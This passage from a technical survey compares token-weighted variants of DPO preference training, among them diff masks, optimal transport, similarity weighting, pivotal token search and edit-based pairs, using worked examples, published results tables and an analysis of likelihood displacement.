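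The methods below don't compare matched tokens one pair at a time, as TBPO does. Most of them use the match to give each token a weight, and then compare the two weighted totals:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i} \omega_i^w\, \ell_i^w - \sum_{j} \omega_j^l\, \ell_j^l, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta),$$

where $\ell$ is a token log-ratio and $\omega$ its weight. DPO sets every weight to 1, and SamPO and LD-DPO are special cases that set the weights by chance or by position.

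### Masks from a text diff

In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a diff-based method for code, which they later renamed Target-DPO. GPT-4o wrote programs and tests, then repaired each failing program until it passed. The passing version became the chosen response and an earlier failing version the rejected one. In one example, the only error in a function for computing sample variance is a line that divides by the number of values instead of by one less.

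The method splits both programs into lines and finds their longest common subsequence, the longest list of lines that occurs in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed. Tokens in the rejected program's lines outside this subsequence get a weight of 1, and its other tokens get 0. Every token of the chosen program keeps a weight of 1.

This rule would change nothing in the worked example if applied to lines, because each response is a single line and the two lines differ. If it were applied to tokens instead, it would give the rejected response a score of −1.0 and raise $\Delta$ from 1.8 to 2.0, but "the", "city" and "of" would still get the same penalty as "Sydney".

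Under DPO, the upward and downward pushes on shared text such as "The capital is" cancel. Target-DPO's mask removes the downward push, so training makes those words more probable as a side effect. When a long program has one wrong line, almost every token in the correct version gets an upward push with little to oppose it, so the loss behaves much like supervised training on the correct program plus a penalty on the faulty line.

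The results fit this description. The table shows the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over nine measures:

| Training | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | CodeQwen1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 45.5% | 49.3% |
| DPO | 45.5% | 47.0% |
| Target-DPO | 48.8% | 52.5% |

On the simpler benchmarks alone, CodeQwen improved from 77.7% to 80.8% with supervised training on the chosen programs and to 82.2% with Target-DPO. Supervised training therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain without using any rejected programs. When Wu and colleagues extended the penalty to one or two lines on either side of each faulty passage, the score fell to 76.4%, below the original 77.7%. When they masked the chosen side as well, so that training used only the changed lines, the model could no longer write working code.

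In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to Chinese dialogues between a therapist and an autistic child. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, which here means affirming a child's wrong answer or following the child away from the exercise. Their diff finds the longest unbroken run of text that both responses contain, then repeats the search on either side of it. In the worked example, it finds "The capital is" and then the full stop.

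TD-DPO gives edited tokens in the rejected response a weight of 2 and shared tokens a weight of 0.5, and does not reweight the chosen response. The rejected response then scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × (−1.0) = −1.9, and $\Delta$ is 2.9. The method is more sensitive to drift than DPO here because the rejected weights add up to 10 and the chosen weights to 5. A fall of 0.1 in every log-ratio therefore widens $\Delta$ by 0.5, compared with 0.3 under DPO.

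Tokenisers do not always split Chinese text where a reader would see an edit, so Lai and colleagues normally ran the diff on characters and mapped the result back to tokens. Running it directly on tokens changed their main score by about half a point.

That score is the non-sycophancy rate, the percentage of test dialogues in which a judge finds no sycophancy in the model's reply. The test has 182 dialogues. In half of them the child makes a factual error, and in the other half the child avoids the question. With GPT-4.1 as judge, the rates were:

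| Training | Llama 3 Chinese 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 61.0% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 79.7% | 86.8% |
| TD-DPO | 88.5% | 89.0% | 92.3% |

A human expert's ratings were within two points of these figures. DPO also made the Qwen model wordy and repetitive. Its replies averaged 17.8 tokens, compared with 9.5 after supervised training and 7.8 with TD-DPO.

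### Optimal transport between two responses

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OTPO, which matches tokens by meaning. It uses optimal transport, the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the least total cost. Each token in the chosen response holds one unit of weight, and each token in the rejected response has room for one unit. Moving weight costs more between tokens that differ more.

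The cost of matching chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$ is $M_{ij} = \lVert h_i^w - h_j^l \rVert_2$, the Euclidean distance between their last-layer hidden states $h_i^w$ and $h_j^l$. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes at a token from that token and everything before it. In the worked example, the costs form a table with five rows and eight columns.

Five units cannot fill eight spaces, so OTPO uses unbalanced transport, which permits a mismatch at a price. If $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the weight moved from chosen token $i$ to rejected token $j$, the method finds the plan that minimises

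$$\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} M_{ij} + \epsilon_1 \sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij} \log \Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2 \big[\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1}) + \mathrm{KL}(\Gamma^\top \mathbf{1}, \mathbf{1})\big].$$

The first term is the transport cost. The second spreads the weight over many pairs, more so when $\epsilon_1$ is large. The last penalises row sums $\Gamma\mathbf{1}$ and column sums $\Gamma^\top\mathbf{1}$ that differ from 1, the weight every token has in DPO.

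A chosen token's weight is its row sum, and a rejected token's weight is its column sum. OTPO then rescales both sets so that each adds up to the length of the shorter response:

$$\omega_i^w = \tau\, \frac{\sum_j \Gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \omega_j^l = \tau\, \frac{\sum_i \Gamma_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \Gamma_{ij}}, \qquad \tau = \min(|y_w|, |y_l|).$$

The words "The capital is" have identical prefixes in both responses, so their hidden states are identical and the distance between their two copies is 0. Suppose the distance is 1 between "Canberra" and "Sydney" and between the two full stops, and 3 for every other pair. With $\epsilon_1$ = 1 and $\epsilon_2$ = 0.2, settings that Li, Huzhang and colleagues used, the weights are:

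| Token | In the chosen response | In the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| The, capital, is | 1.17 each | 1.01 each |
| Canberra | 0.74 | |
| the, city, of | | 0.28 each |
| Sydney | | 0.57 |
| . | 0.74 | 0.74 × 0.77 = 0.57 |

Unlike either diff-based method, OTPO gives "Sydney" twice the weight of the harmless words before it. But the largest weights go to "The capital is", where the two pushes almost cancel. Spreading the five units evenly over the rejected response would give "Sydney" 0.625, slightly more than OTPO does. $\Delta$ is about 1.08.

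The loss depends on the transport plan only through its row and column sums. Two plans with the same sums would train the model in the same way even if they paired the tokens quite differently, so the plan sets the token weights rather than comparing matched tokens.

Li, Huzhang and colleagues want content that both responses share to count for more. They compare this to majority voting, reasoning that if two responses from the same model both contain a statement, it probably addresses the question, while the parts that differ are more likely to be extras. In one of their examples, the chosen response names Paris as the capital of France and then mentions its art and culture, while the rejected one hedges and then lists writers born there. The published weights for the chosen response include 1.24 for "Paris" and 0.84 for "art", as intended. But the highest weight, 1.48, goes to the opening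 "The", and the comma after "Paris" gets 1.28.

In the OTPO experiments, Llama 3 models were trained on the best and worst of five or ten of their own responses to each prompt, as scored by a reward model. OTPO had the highest length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four combinations of model and dataset. It led DPO by 5.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and by 0.5 to 1.7 points in the other three combinations. On Reddit summaries, it beat the next-best method, SamPO, by 8.6 points, although the evaluation favoured brevity by counting every summary of more than 48 words as a loss.

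Variants of the method show where the largest gain came from:

| Weights | Length-corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| Transport, with each response keeping its own total | 48.5% | 52.1% |
| Uniform, with both totals set to the shorter length | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| Simple similarity, with both totals set to the shorter length | 53.3% | 46.1% |
| OTPO | 53.4% | 47.6% |

Equal totals alone account for about 85% of the improvement in the corrected score. Transport without equal totals improves on DPO by less than half a point. Simple similarity, which compares each token with the average of the other response, does nearly as well as the full transport plan.

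Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PLOT*, also use optimal transport, but not between two responses. They add a term to the DPO loss for the cost of moving the model's distribution over its vocabulary to a fixed target. The target comes from word counts. If $d_i$ is a token's share of all chosen text minus its share of all rejected text, the method subtracts the lowest such difference, $d_{\min}$, and rescales. Because the differences add up to zero, the target probability in a vocabulary of $n$ tokens is

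$$p_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac{d_i}{|d_{\min}|}\right).$$

If the worked example were the whole dataset and the vocabulary had 50,000 tokens, "Canberra" would have a target of 2.6/50,000, "Sydney" would have 0, and each token that appears in neither response would have 1/50,000. Nearly all of the target would therefore lie on tokens in neither response. The transport distance between two tokens is the difference between the lengths of their embeddings, the vectors that represent them, so unrelated words can be close together.

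PLOT still made models more resistant to attempts to elicit harmful answers. One automated attack succeeded against a small Llama model 25.8% of the time after DPO and 16.9% of the time with PLOT added. The rate was 17.8% when the researchers replaced the embedding costs with a flat cost for any two different tokens, so the relations between words contributed little to the improvement.

### Lowering the weight of similar tokens

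Ambiguity awareness optimisation (AAO), from Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, also looks for similar tokens but gives them less weight. It compares input embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before the model has taken any context into account. Each token's similarity $S$ is the highest cosine similarity it has with any token of the other response, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its weight is then

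$$\omega = \begin{cases} (1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a, \\ 1 & \text{if } b \le S \le a, \\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b, \end{cases}$$

where a small neural network sets the thresholds $a$ and $b$ during training. The formula for the rescaling contains a slip. It uses a separate scale for each token, which would give every token a similarity of 1 and a weight of 0. The description in words suggests one scale for all pairs of tokens.

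With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, "The capital is" and the full stops get a weight of 0. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a similarity of 0.6, both get 1. If the closest match for "city" and for "of" is 0.4, each gets 1.4, more than "Sydney", because the formula gives extra weight to tokens below the lower threshold. But that extra weight shrinks as similarity falls, so a word unlike anything in the other response would get only 1. If "Canberra" and "Sydney" had a similarity of 0.9, their weights would fall to 0.01, and the method would effectively discard the two words that decide the preference.

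Li, Yin and colleagues argue that DPO pushes the probability of a shared word up in one response and down in the other, and that this conflict slows learning. The argument is incomplete, because where the two pushes cancel, lowering the word's weight equally in both responses changes nothing. The weights can therefore matter only where the pushes do not cancel. Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that a rigorous analysis, which would track these gradients during training, is still needed.

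On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, AAO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from DPO's 22.5% to 28.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 26.0% to 41.0%. Random token weights gave 19.1% and 25.4%, so the choice of weights matters. But to train its thresholds, AAO also adds a term that rewards a high probability for the chosen response. If this term also updates the language model, it amounts to supervised training and could explain part of the gain.

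### Whether shared text should count

OTPO raises the weight of matched tokens, while AAO and Target-DPO lower or remove it, and each is reported to improve on DPO. When Lai and colleagues gave shared tokens a weight of zero in both responses, the non-sycophancy rate fell from 92.31% to 87.91%, still about one percentage point above DPO. They conclude that shared tokens limit the model's drift.

The gap amounts to 8 dialogues out of 182, so chance could account for much of it. The comparison also changes several things together, because TD-DPO keeps every chosen token at full weight and doubles the weight of edited tokens in the rejected response. Their other variants help to separate these factors. In the table, each pair of weights gives the edited tokens first and the shared tokens second. The net push is the chosen weight minus the rejected weight for words that come before the first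 difference, such as "The capital is":

| Variant | Chosen weights | Rejected weights | Net push | Non-sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on chosen side only | 2, 0.5 | 1, 1 | −0.5 | 80.8% |
| DPO | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 86.8% |
| Shared tokens removed | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 87.9% |
| Weights on both sides | 2, 0.5 | 2, 0.5 | 0 | 90.1% |
| TD-DPO | 1, 1 | 2, 0.5 | +0.5 | 92.3% |

The model scored worst when the net push made the shared opening less probable, best when it made the opening more probable, and in between for the three variants in which the pushes cancel. The variant with weights on the chosen side only also produced the most repetitive replies. These results come from one model on a small test, but Target-DPO shows the same pattern on code. Its mask on the rejected side leaves a net push of +1 on shared text and improved the models, whereas masking both sides removed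 that push and ruined them.

This would explain part of the disagreement. When two responses open identically, OTPO gives both copies of the opening a high weight and AAO gives both a low one, but either way the opening exerts little or no net push on the model. OTPO's large weights there mainly use up part of a fixed total weight. Giving both responses the same total weight accounts for most of OTPO's gain on UltraFeedback, so that gain is little evidence either way on whether matched tokens deserve more weight.

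What counts as a match also differs between the methods. In a diff, only identical text matches, and in a repaired program that text is background to the fix. In OTPO and AAO, words with similar meanings also match, and those words may decide the preference. For example, "Canberra" and "Sydney" are similar because they are rival answers to the same question, so it makes sense to raise their weight and lower the weight of an identical "The capital is".

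The training data also differ. OTPO's pairs are separately written answers, so a statement that appears in both is likely to be the point of the answer, while Target-DPO's pairs are versions of one program, so lines that appear in both are likely to be correct. OTPO did poorly outside its own setting, scoring exactly the same as DPO on the sycophancy test with the Llama and Yi models and about 3 points higher with Qwen. To settle whether matched tokens should count for more, an experiment would have to vary their weight while holding the total weights and the net push on shared text constant.

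### Where matching fails

Most of these methods fail on the worked example if the chosen response is changed to "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." A diff of the tokens then finds "The capital is" and "Sydney." in both responses, which leaves "the city of" as the only edited text in the rejected one. TD-DPO would give "Sydney" a weight of 0.5 and the three harmless words a weight of 2 each. A token version of Target-DPO would ignore "Sydney". So would AAO, because the word's input embedding is the same in both responses. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, criticise AAO for this and give the example of a wrong "2" in a calculation that counts as shared because the chosen response has a "2" elsewhere.

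OTPO handles this case better. Its hidden states reflect the context, and a high weight on both copies of "Sydney" would correctly raise the word's probability after "Canberra, not" and lower it after "the city of".

A diff can only match text that appears in the same order in both responses. If the chosen response is "Canberra is the capital." and the rejected one is "The capital is Sydney.", a diff can match "is" or "capital" but not both. If it matches "is", it treats "capital" as an edit and penalises it in the rejected response. Transport can match text in any order. For "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France", OTPO gave the shared statement weights above 1.5. But both statements are correct, so those weights mostly teach the model to prefer one word order.

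Sometimes one word corresponds to several. If the rejected response used "the largest city in New South Wales" in place of "Sydney", no single token would be a good match for "Canberra". AAO uses only the closest token, so it would not match the word to the phrase. Transport can divide the weight of "Canberra" among several tokens, but it still measures the distance to each token separately, not to the phrase as a whole. The tokeniser can create the same problem by splitting a word. If "Canberra" becomes "Can" and "berra", the input embedding of "Can" may resemble that of the verb, and "berra" has no natural match.

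The part of a response that explains the preference may also have no counterpart in the other response. Suppose an annotator preferred "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney." to "The capital is Canberra." Every token of the rejected response also occurs in the chosen one, so a token version of Target-DPO would have nothing to penalise and would only raise the probability of the chosen response. The same happens when the rejected response is a program whose only fault is a missing check. OTPO tends to give unmatched words low weights, which suits a digression about French writers but not a correction or warning that led the annotator to choose the response.

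## Pairs built to differ in one place

Two responses don't need matching if they are identical except for one token, step or span. In the worked example, one could keep "The capital is the city of" and compare only "Canberra" with "Sydney". Both words follow the same prefix, so the same-prefix loss applies and the value of the prefix cancels. Ordinary preference datasets contain few such pairs, so developers have to build them.

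### Pivotal token search

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, built one-token pairs automatically for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model from Microsoft. They doubted that comparing token probabilities is very meaningful after two texts diverge, and wanted the training signal to come from the first tokens that differ.

Their method looks for pivotal tokens, which sharply change the model's chance of reaching a correct answer. To estimate that chance at a given prefix, it samples many completions and checks each one against a known answer or, for code, a set of tests. In one example, GPT-4o solved a mathematics problem on which it initially had a 31% chance of success. The word "negative" sharply raised that chance, and a later "(a)" lowered it again. DPO on the whole solution would have raised the probability of both tokens, because the solution was the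 chosen response.

Estimating the success rate after every token would be slow, so the method searches recursively. It compares the rates at the start and end of a passage. If they differ by less than a threshold, or if the passage is a single token, the search stops. Otherwise the method splits the passage in two and repeats the comparison on each part. Tokens that change the rate by at least the threshold are called pivotal.

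Suppose again that after "The capital is" the model writes "Canberra" or "the" with equal probability, and that "the city of" leads to either city with equal probability. The success rates along the rejected response are then:

| Last token written | (none) | The | capital | is | the | city | of | Sydney | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

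With a threshold of 0.2, the search first splits the response into two halves of four tokens. The rate falls by 0.25 across "The capital is the" and by 0.5 across the rest, so the search splits both halves again. It finds two pivotal tokens, "the" and "Sydney", after seven estimates instead of nine. The saving is larger in long solutions, where most passages need no splitting. With a threshold of 0.3, only "Sydney" would be pivotal.

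The search can miss pivotal tokens when a lucky token and an unlucky one fall in the same passage, as "negative" and "(a)" might, because the success rates at the two ends of the passage can be almost equal. Abdin and colleagues note that the search finds every pivotal token only if the success rate moves mostly in one direction.

At each pivotal position, the prefix becomes the prompt, and the pair consists of one token that raises the success rate and one that lowers it. For "Sydney", the pair compares it with "Canberra" after "The capital is the city of". For "the", the pair is again with "Canberra", which is preferred after "The capital is". TBPO also makes this second comparison, but bases it on a label for the whole response, whereas here it is based on measured success rates of 1 for "Canberra" and 0.5 for "the". If the reference model writes the completions, the success rate is also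 the quantity that TDPO calls $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the label and the loss measure the same thing.

The preference for "Canberra" over "the" holds only for this model, and only until it learns to write "Canberra" after "the city of". Abdin and colleagues found that pivotal tokens are often choices that suit the model less well, rather than mistakes. In one physics problem, the model did better after "Given the" than after "Given that". In an algebra problem, two ways of clearing the denominators were equally valid, but the model was more reliable with one of them.

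They searched only questions with a success rate between 0.2 and 0.8, since very easy and very hard questions have few pivotal tokens. The resulting dataset had about 250,000 examples, more than half of them from multiple-choice questions. Phi-4 trained on these pairs first and then on about 850,000 pairs of full responses, most of which GPT-4o had judged:

| Test | Supervised only | Pivotal tokens only | Full responses only | Both |
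|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

In mathematics, the pivotal tokens account for the whole gain. The gain of almost ten points on Arena-Hard is more surprising, because the pairs came mainly from questions with checkable answers. But the pivotal-token stage also added new questions and verified answers. A fairer test would compare the one-token format with training on full correct and incorrect solutions to the same questions, but the Phi-4 report does not include this comparison.

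### Steps and edits at the point of failure

Step-DPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, changes one step of a solution instead of one token. It finds the first wrong step in a solution with a wrong answer. The model then continues from the correct steps before that error until it reaches the right answer, and the first step of this continuation becomes the chosen step. The loss is the same-prefix loss with the corrected and wrong steps in place of the two tokens.

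The two steps share a start, so the value there cancels and only the values at their ends remain. Those values belong in the comparison if the label reflects where each step leads. For the corrected step it does, because that step comes from a solution that reached the right answer. For the wrong step it may not, because a judge may be looking only at the step itself, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake.

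Two steps that share a prefix can still differ in length. If "Canberra." and "the city of Sydney." are the two steps after "The capital is", one has two tokens and the other five. If every token's log-ratio falls by 0.1, the difference between their sums grows by 0.3. Only one-token pairs avoid this problem by design.

*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a method that comes close to one-token pairs by training a model on very short edits to its own reasoning. The model first writes its reasoning under an instruction such as "use no commas" or "reason in Chinese". An editor (a script or GPT-5) then finds the first place where the text breaks the instruction and proposes the smallest repair. The training target starts with the first token that the repair changes and grows one token at a time for as long as the model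 would otherwise return to its original text. The average target is shorter than two tokens.

The model then continues from the repaired text, and the editor looks for the next violation. After at most ten edits, the procedure either has a compliant response or discards the example. Training raises the probability of the edited tokens and adds a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the text between them. In the tests on Qwen3-32B, the first two columns give the percentage of responses that followed the instruction, and the last gives accuracy on olympiad mathematics without any such instruction:

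| Training | Trained instructions | New instructions | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| All tokens of the edited responses | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Complete responses from GPT-5 | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Edits, made once before training | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits, renewed during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The rows for "all tokens" and for edits made once use the same responses, so the gap between 40% and 87% is good evidence for concentrating the loss on the point of failure. The KL penalty does not explain the gap, since compliance was still 85% without it. The penalty mattered more for new instructions, where removing it cut compliance from 68% to 30%.

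These results are not evidence for DPO, because the method does not train against the original tokens. Yakovleva and colleagues write out a DPO version, the same-prefix loss with the edit as the chosen span and the model's original text as the rejected one, but leave its comparison to future work. The two losses would act differently even on a single token. Raising the probability of "Canberra" after "The capital is" lowers the raw score of every other word in proportion to its probability, including a harmless "the". DPO with "Sydney" as the rejected word lowers only the raw score of "Sydney". A study of text-span annotation found that DPO on stepwise edits could degenerate, even though this narrower effect seems like an advantage.

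### Corrections inside a full response

Other methods correct parts of a response but keep the surrounding text in the pair. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to reduce hallucinations, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support. Annotators rewrote the false segments in a model's answers, producing about 1,400 pairs. The responses averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, so most pairs differed in more than one place, and only the first correction had a fully shared prefix.

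The loss gives corrected tokens more weight. If $y_u$ is the unchanged text and $y_c$ the corrected text, a response's score is $\beta$ times

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{t \in y_u} \ell_t + \gamma \sum_{t \in y_c} \ell_t\right], \qquad N = |y_u| + \gamma |y_c|,$$

where $\ell_t$ is the token log-ratio and $\gamma$ was 5. Dividing by $N$ stops longer responses from scoring higher simply because of their length. If an annotator corrects "the city of Sydney" to "the city of Canberra", each response has seven unchanged tokens and one changed one, so $N$ is 12 for both. "Sydney" then has a weight of 5/12, compared with 1/8 in a plain average.

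The paper's headline result is a 34.8% reduction in hallucinations. This is a relative figure for invented or wrong objects, which fell from 33.6% to 21.9% of responses. The share of responses with any kind of hallucination fell by about a quarter. The following percentages come from human ratings of 146 responses:

| Training | Objects | Positions | Numbers | Any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 74.7 |
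| Extra visual questions only | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 65.1 |
| Corrections with plain DPO | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 57.5 |
| Corrections with weighted loss | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |

Most of the reduction in object errors came from the corrections themselves, and plain DPO worked as well with them as the weighted loss did. For hallucinations of any kind, the weighted loss was better by two points, or three responses. About half of the overall improvement came from extra training on ordinary visual questions. The evidence for corrected pairs is therefore stronger than the evidence for the weights. Yu and colleagues also found that 200 corrections reduced hallucinations about as much as another project's set of ordinary preference labels, which was ten times the size.

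HALVA, a phrase-level method from 2024, starts from a correct image description and replaces a phrase with a false one. Its loss compares the probabilities of the two phrases instead of the two full descriptions. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (Nam and Jeong, 2026) compared HALVA with other methods on detailed image descriptions. In a 7-billion-parameter model, HALVA lowered the share of descriptions with an invented object from 51.3% to 41.3%. In a 13-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 44.6% to 47.3%, although the share of object mentions that were false fell from 22.1% to 12.8%.

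Nam and Jeong argue that inserted errors and outside corrections take the training text too far from what the model itself would write. Their method, ViPSy, samples both responses from the model and reduced the rate in the smaller model to 4.0%, while two other methods that inserted errors or corrected responses left it at 31.6% and 39.0%. But the methods also differ in their data and judges, and in the larger model a method based on corrections reached 5.0%, better than the 6.0% of one method designed to stay close to the model's own text. Pivotal token search avoids the issue because both tokens can come from the model's own completions.

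*Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pair-wise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) converts ordinary preference pairs into pairs whose responses are more alike. Its method, BMC, uses GPT-4 to revise the rejected response where it is worse than the chosen one, which serves as a guide. The revision replaces the chosen response. In the worked example, GPT-4 might produce "The capital is the city of Canberra.", which differs from the rejected response in only one word.

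BMC also raises the weight of the tokens that differ. If $\pi$ is the policy's current probability for such a token, its weight is $1 + \min(1/\pi, \delta)$, and a $\delta$ of about 3 gave the best results. Other tokens keep a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues wanted to penalise the start of a wrong span more, because they observed that its first token usually has a low probability, while the later ones are almost certain once the first is in place. In the original span "the city of Sydney", if the policy gives "the" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, both get a weight of 3, while the near-certain "city" and "of" get 2.

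Separate tests show the effect of each part. The first two columns are average accuracies for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and the last two are AlpacaEval 2 win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Training | Question answering | Mathematics | Length-corrected | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.3 | 48.3 | 16.0 | 14.8 |
| Weights only | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 | 15.2 |
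| Rewritten pairs only | 63.4 | 49.1 | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| Both | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 | 16.8 |

Rewriting the pairs improved every measure more than the weights did, except the uncorrected win rate, which fell slightly. The answers were about a quarter shorter, so the gain on AlpacaEval depends on the correction for length. Revising with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model worked nearly as well as revising with GPT-4. Making the chosen response worse instead of improving the rejected one lowered the length-corrected win rate from 22.4% to 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at imitating realistic mistakes, which would also be a problem for methods that insert errors.

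The rewritten pairs were still far from minimal. Among the sixth of UltraFeedback pairs whose original responses were most alike, rewriting reduced the average edit distance from 0.57 to 0.45, where 0 means identical texts. When two answers to an open-ended request differ in content, organisation and tone, a small edit cannot give the worse answer everything that made the other better.

### Shared text before the edit

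In *Marco-o1 v2*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) considered shared openings harmful to DPO. They trained small models on long solutions from a search tree, where a correct and an incorrect path can share many steps. They paired each correct solution with the incorrect one that shared the shortest opening with it, then masked that opening by setting its log-probabilities to zero.

This mask changes nothing in plain DPO, because a shared opening such as "The capital is" already cancels in both the margin and the gradient. The opening also cancels in the DPO variant that Yin and colleagues used, which allows for some wrong labels, because its loss also depends only on the margin.

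Masking the shared opening matters when its tokens have different weights in the two responses, as they do under averaging when the responses differ in length. With RLHF-V's normaliser, each opening token in the original worked example has a weight of 1/9 on the chosen side and 1/24 on the rejected side, because the edited spans differ in length. Training on that example makes the opening more probable under either scheme. With BMC's weights, the opening's contributions still cancel, because shared tokens have a weight of 1 in both responses and there is no division by length.

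*Marco-o1 v2* can't show whether masking helps DPO, because it added the mask to a loss that already included supervised training on the chosen solution. With the mask, accuracy rose from 48.6% to 51.0% on MATH and from 8.6% to 12.6% on a planning test, but fell from 10.0% to 8.0% on a harder mathematics test and from 78.9% to 77.2% on English instructions. These changes must be chance variation between runs if the mask covered only the DPO part of the loss, but reflect less training on the openings of solutions if it also covered the supervised part.

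### Shared text after the edit

Text after an edit does not cancel in the same way, because it follows a different prefix in each version. Even the full stops in "The capital is the city of Canberra." and "The capital is the city of Sydney." follow different text. A longer ending may suit only one version. For example, "which is famous for its opera house" would be true of Sydney but false of Canberra.

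This shared ending can cause the main failure of near-identical pairs, in which DPO makes the chosen response less probable while the margin grows. Researchers call this fall in probability likelihood displacement, and it can have other causes, such as a reference model already trained on the chosen responses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trace it to an effect they call gradient entanglement in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*.

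Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. For a small training step, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

$$\Delta_w = C\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta_l = C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \lVert g_l \rVert^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when a change that makes one response more probable does the same for the other. Suppose $\lVert g_w \rVert^2$ is 4, $\lVert g_l \rVert^2$ is 9 and the inner product is 5. The chosen log-probability then falls by $C$ and the rejected one by $4C$. The margin still grows by $3C$, so the loss improves. With other values, both responses can become more probable.

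Similar responses tend to have a large inner product, but the effect varies by position. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that differs in a single token. The first-order effect is zero before that token, and the chosen word becomes more probable at the token itself. DPO pushes each later token up in one context and down in a very similar one, and under certain assumptions the net effect lowers its probability in the chosen response.

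To see why, suppose a full stop has a probability of 0.9 after "the city of Canberra" and 0.7 after "the city of Sydney", a comma has the remaining probability, and the contexts are so similar that any change to the model's raw scores affects both equally. Training on the chosen response raises the full stop's raw score in proportion to 1 − 0.9, and training on the rejected response lowers it in proportion to 1 − 0.7. The net change is −0.2 for the full stop and +0.2 for the comma. In the chosen response, this lowers the log-probability of the full stop by 0.04 units, while the log-probability of "Canberra" rises by 1 unit if both cities started at 0.5. About 25 such tokens after the edit would cancel that gain, and more would make the whole chosen response less probable.

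The analysis assumes that the ending is more probable after the correct word than after the wrong one. This is plausible for a response that was written correctly from the start. It is less plausible when an annotator has corrected one word and left an ending that suited the mistake, and the sign can then reverse. Real models also don't treat two contexts as identical, so the figure of 25 tokens is only an illustration.

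Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small GPT-2 model to label the sentiment of tweets. In one dataset, the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In the others, the same ending followed both words, either "sentiment" or the longer "sentiment based on my judgement". The log-probability of the chosen response rose for the single words but fell with either ending, and it fell further with the longer one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for the shared words were often almost parallel. These results support the role of the shared ending, but the log-probability fell even though the inner product had not crossed the threshold in the formula. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the small-step approximation was too loose.

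Their paper also cites earlier work by Pal and colleagues, who saw the chosen log-probability fall under DPO when the responses in each pair were only a few edits apart. Jiang and colleagues' data show a less clear pattern. When they trained models with plain DPO on separate sixths of UltraFeedback, the most similar pairs gave the lowest length-corrected win rate, 7.7%, but the least similar pairs gave only 7.9%. The best result, 10.5%, came from pairs in between.

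The probability of the whole chosen response can fall while the probability of the corrected word rises, and that rise may be all that the edit was meant to achieve. It still matters where the lost probability goes. In the example with the full stop it goes to a comma, but it could go to worse text, since the loss depends only on the two responses in the pair. One-token pairs, like those from pivotal token search, have no later tokens that could lose probability. Yuan and colleagues prove in a simplified model that, for such pairs, a DPO step raises the probability of the chosen token and lowers that of the rejected one.

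### Keeping the chosen text probable

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

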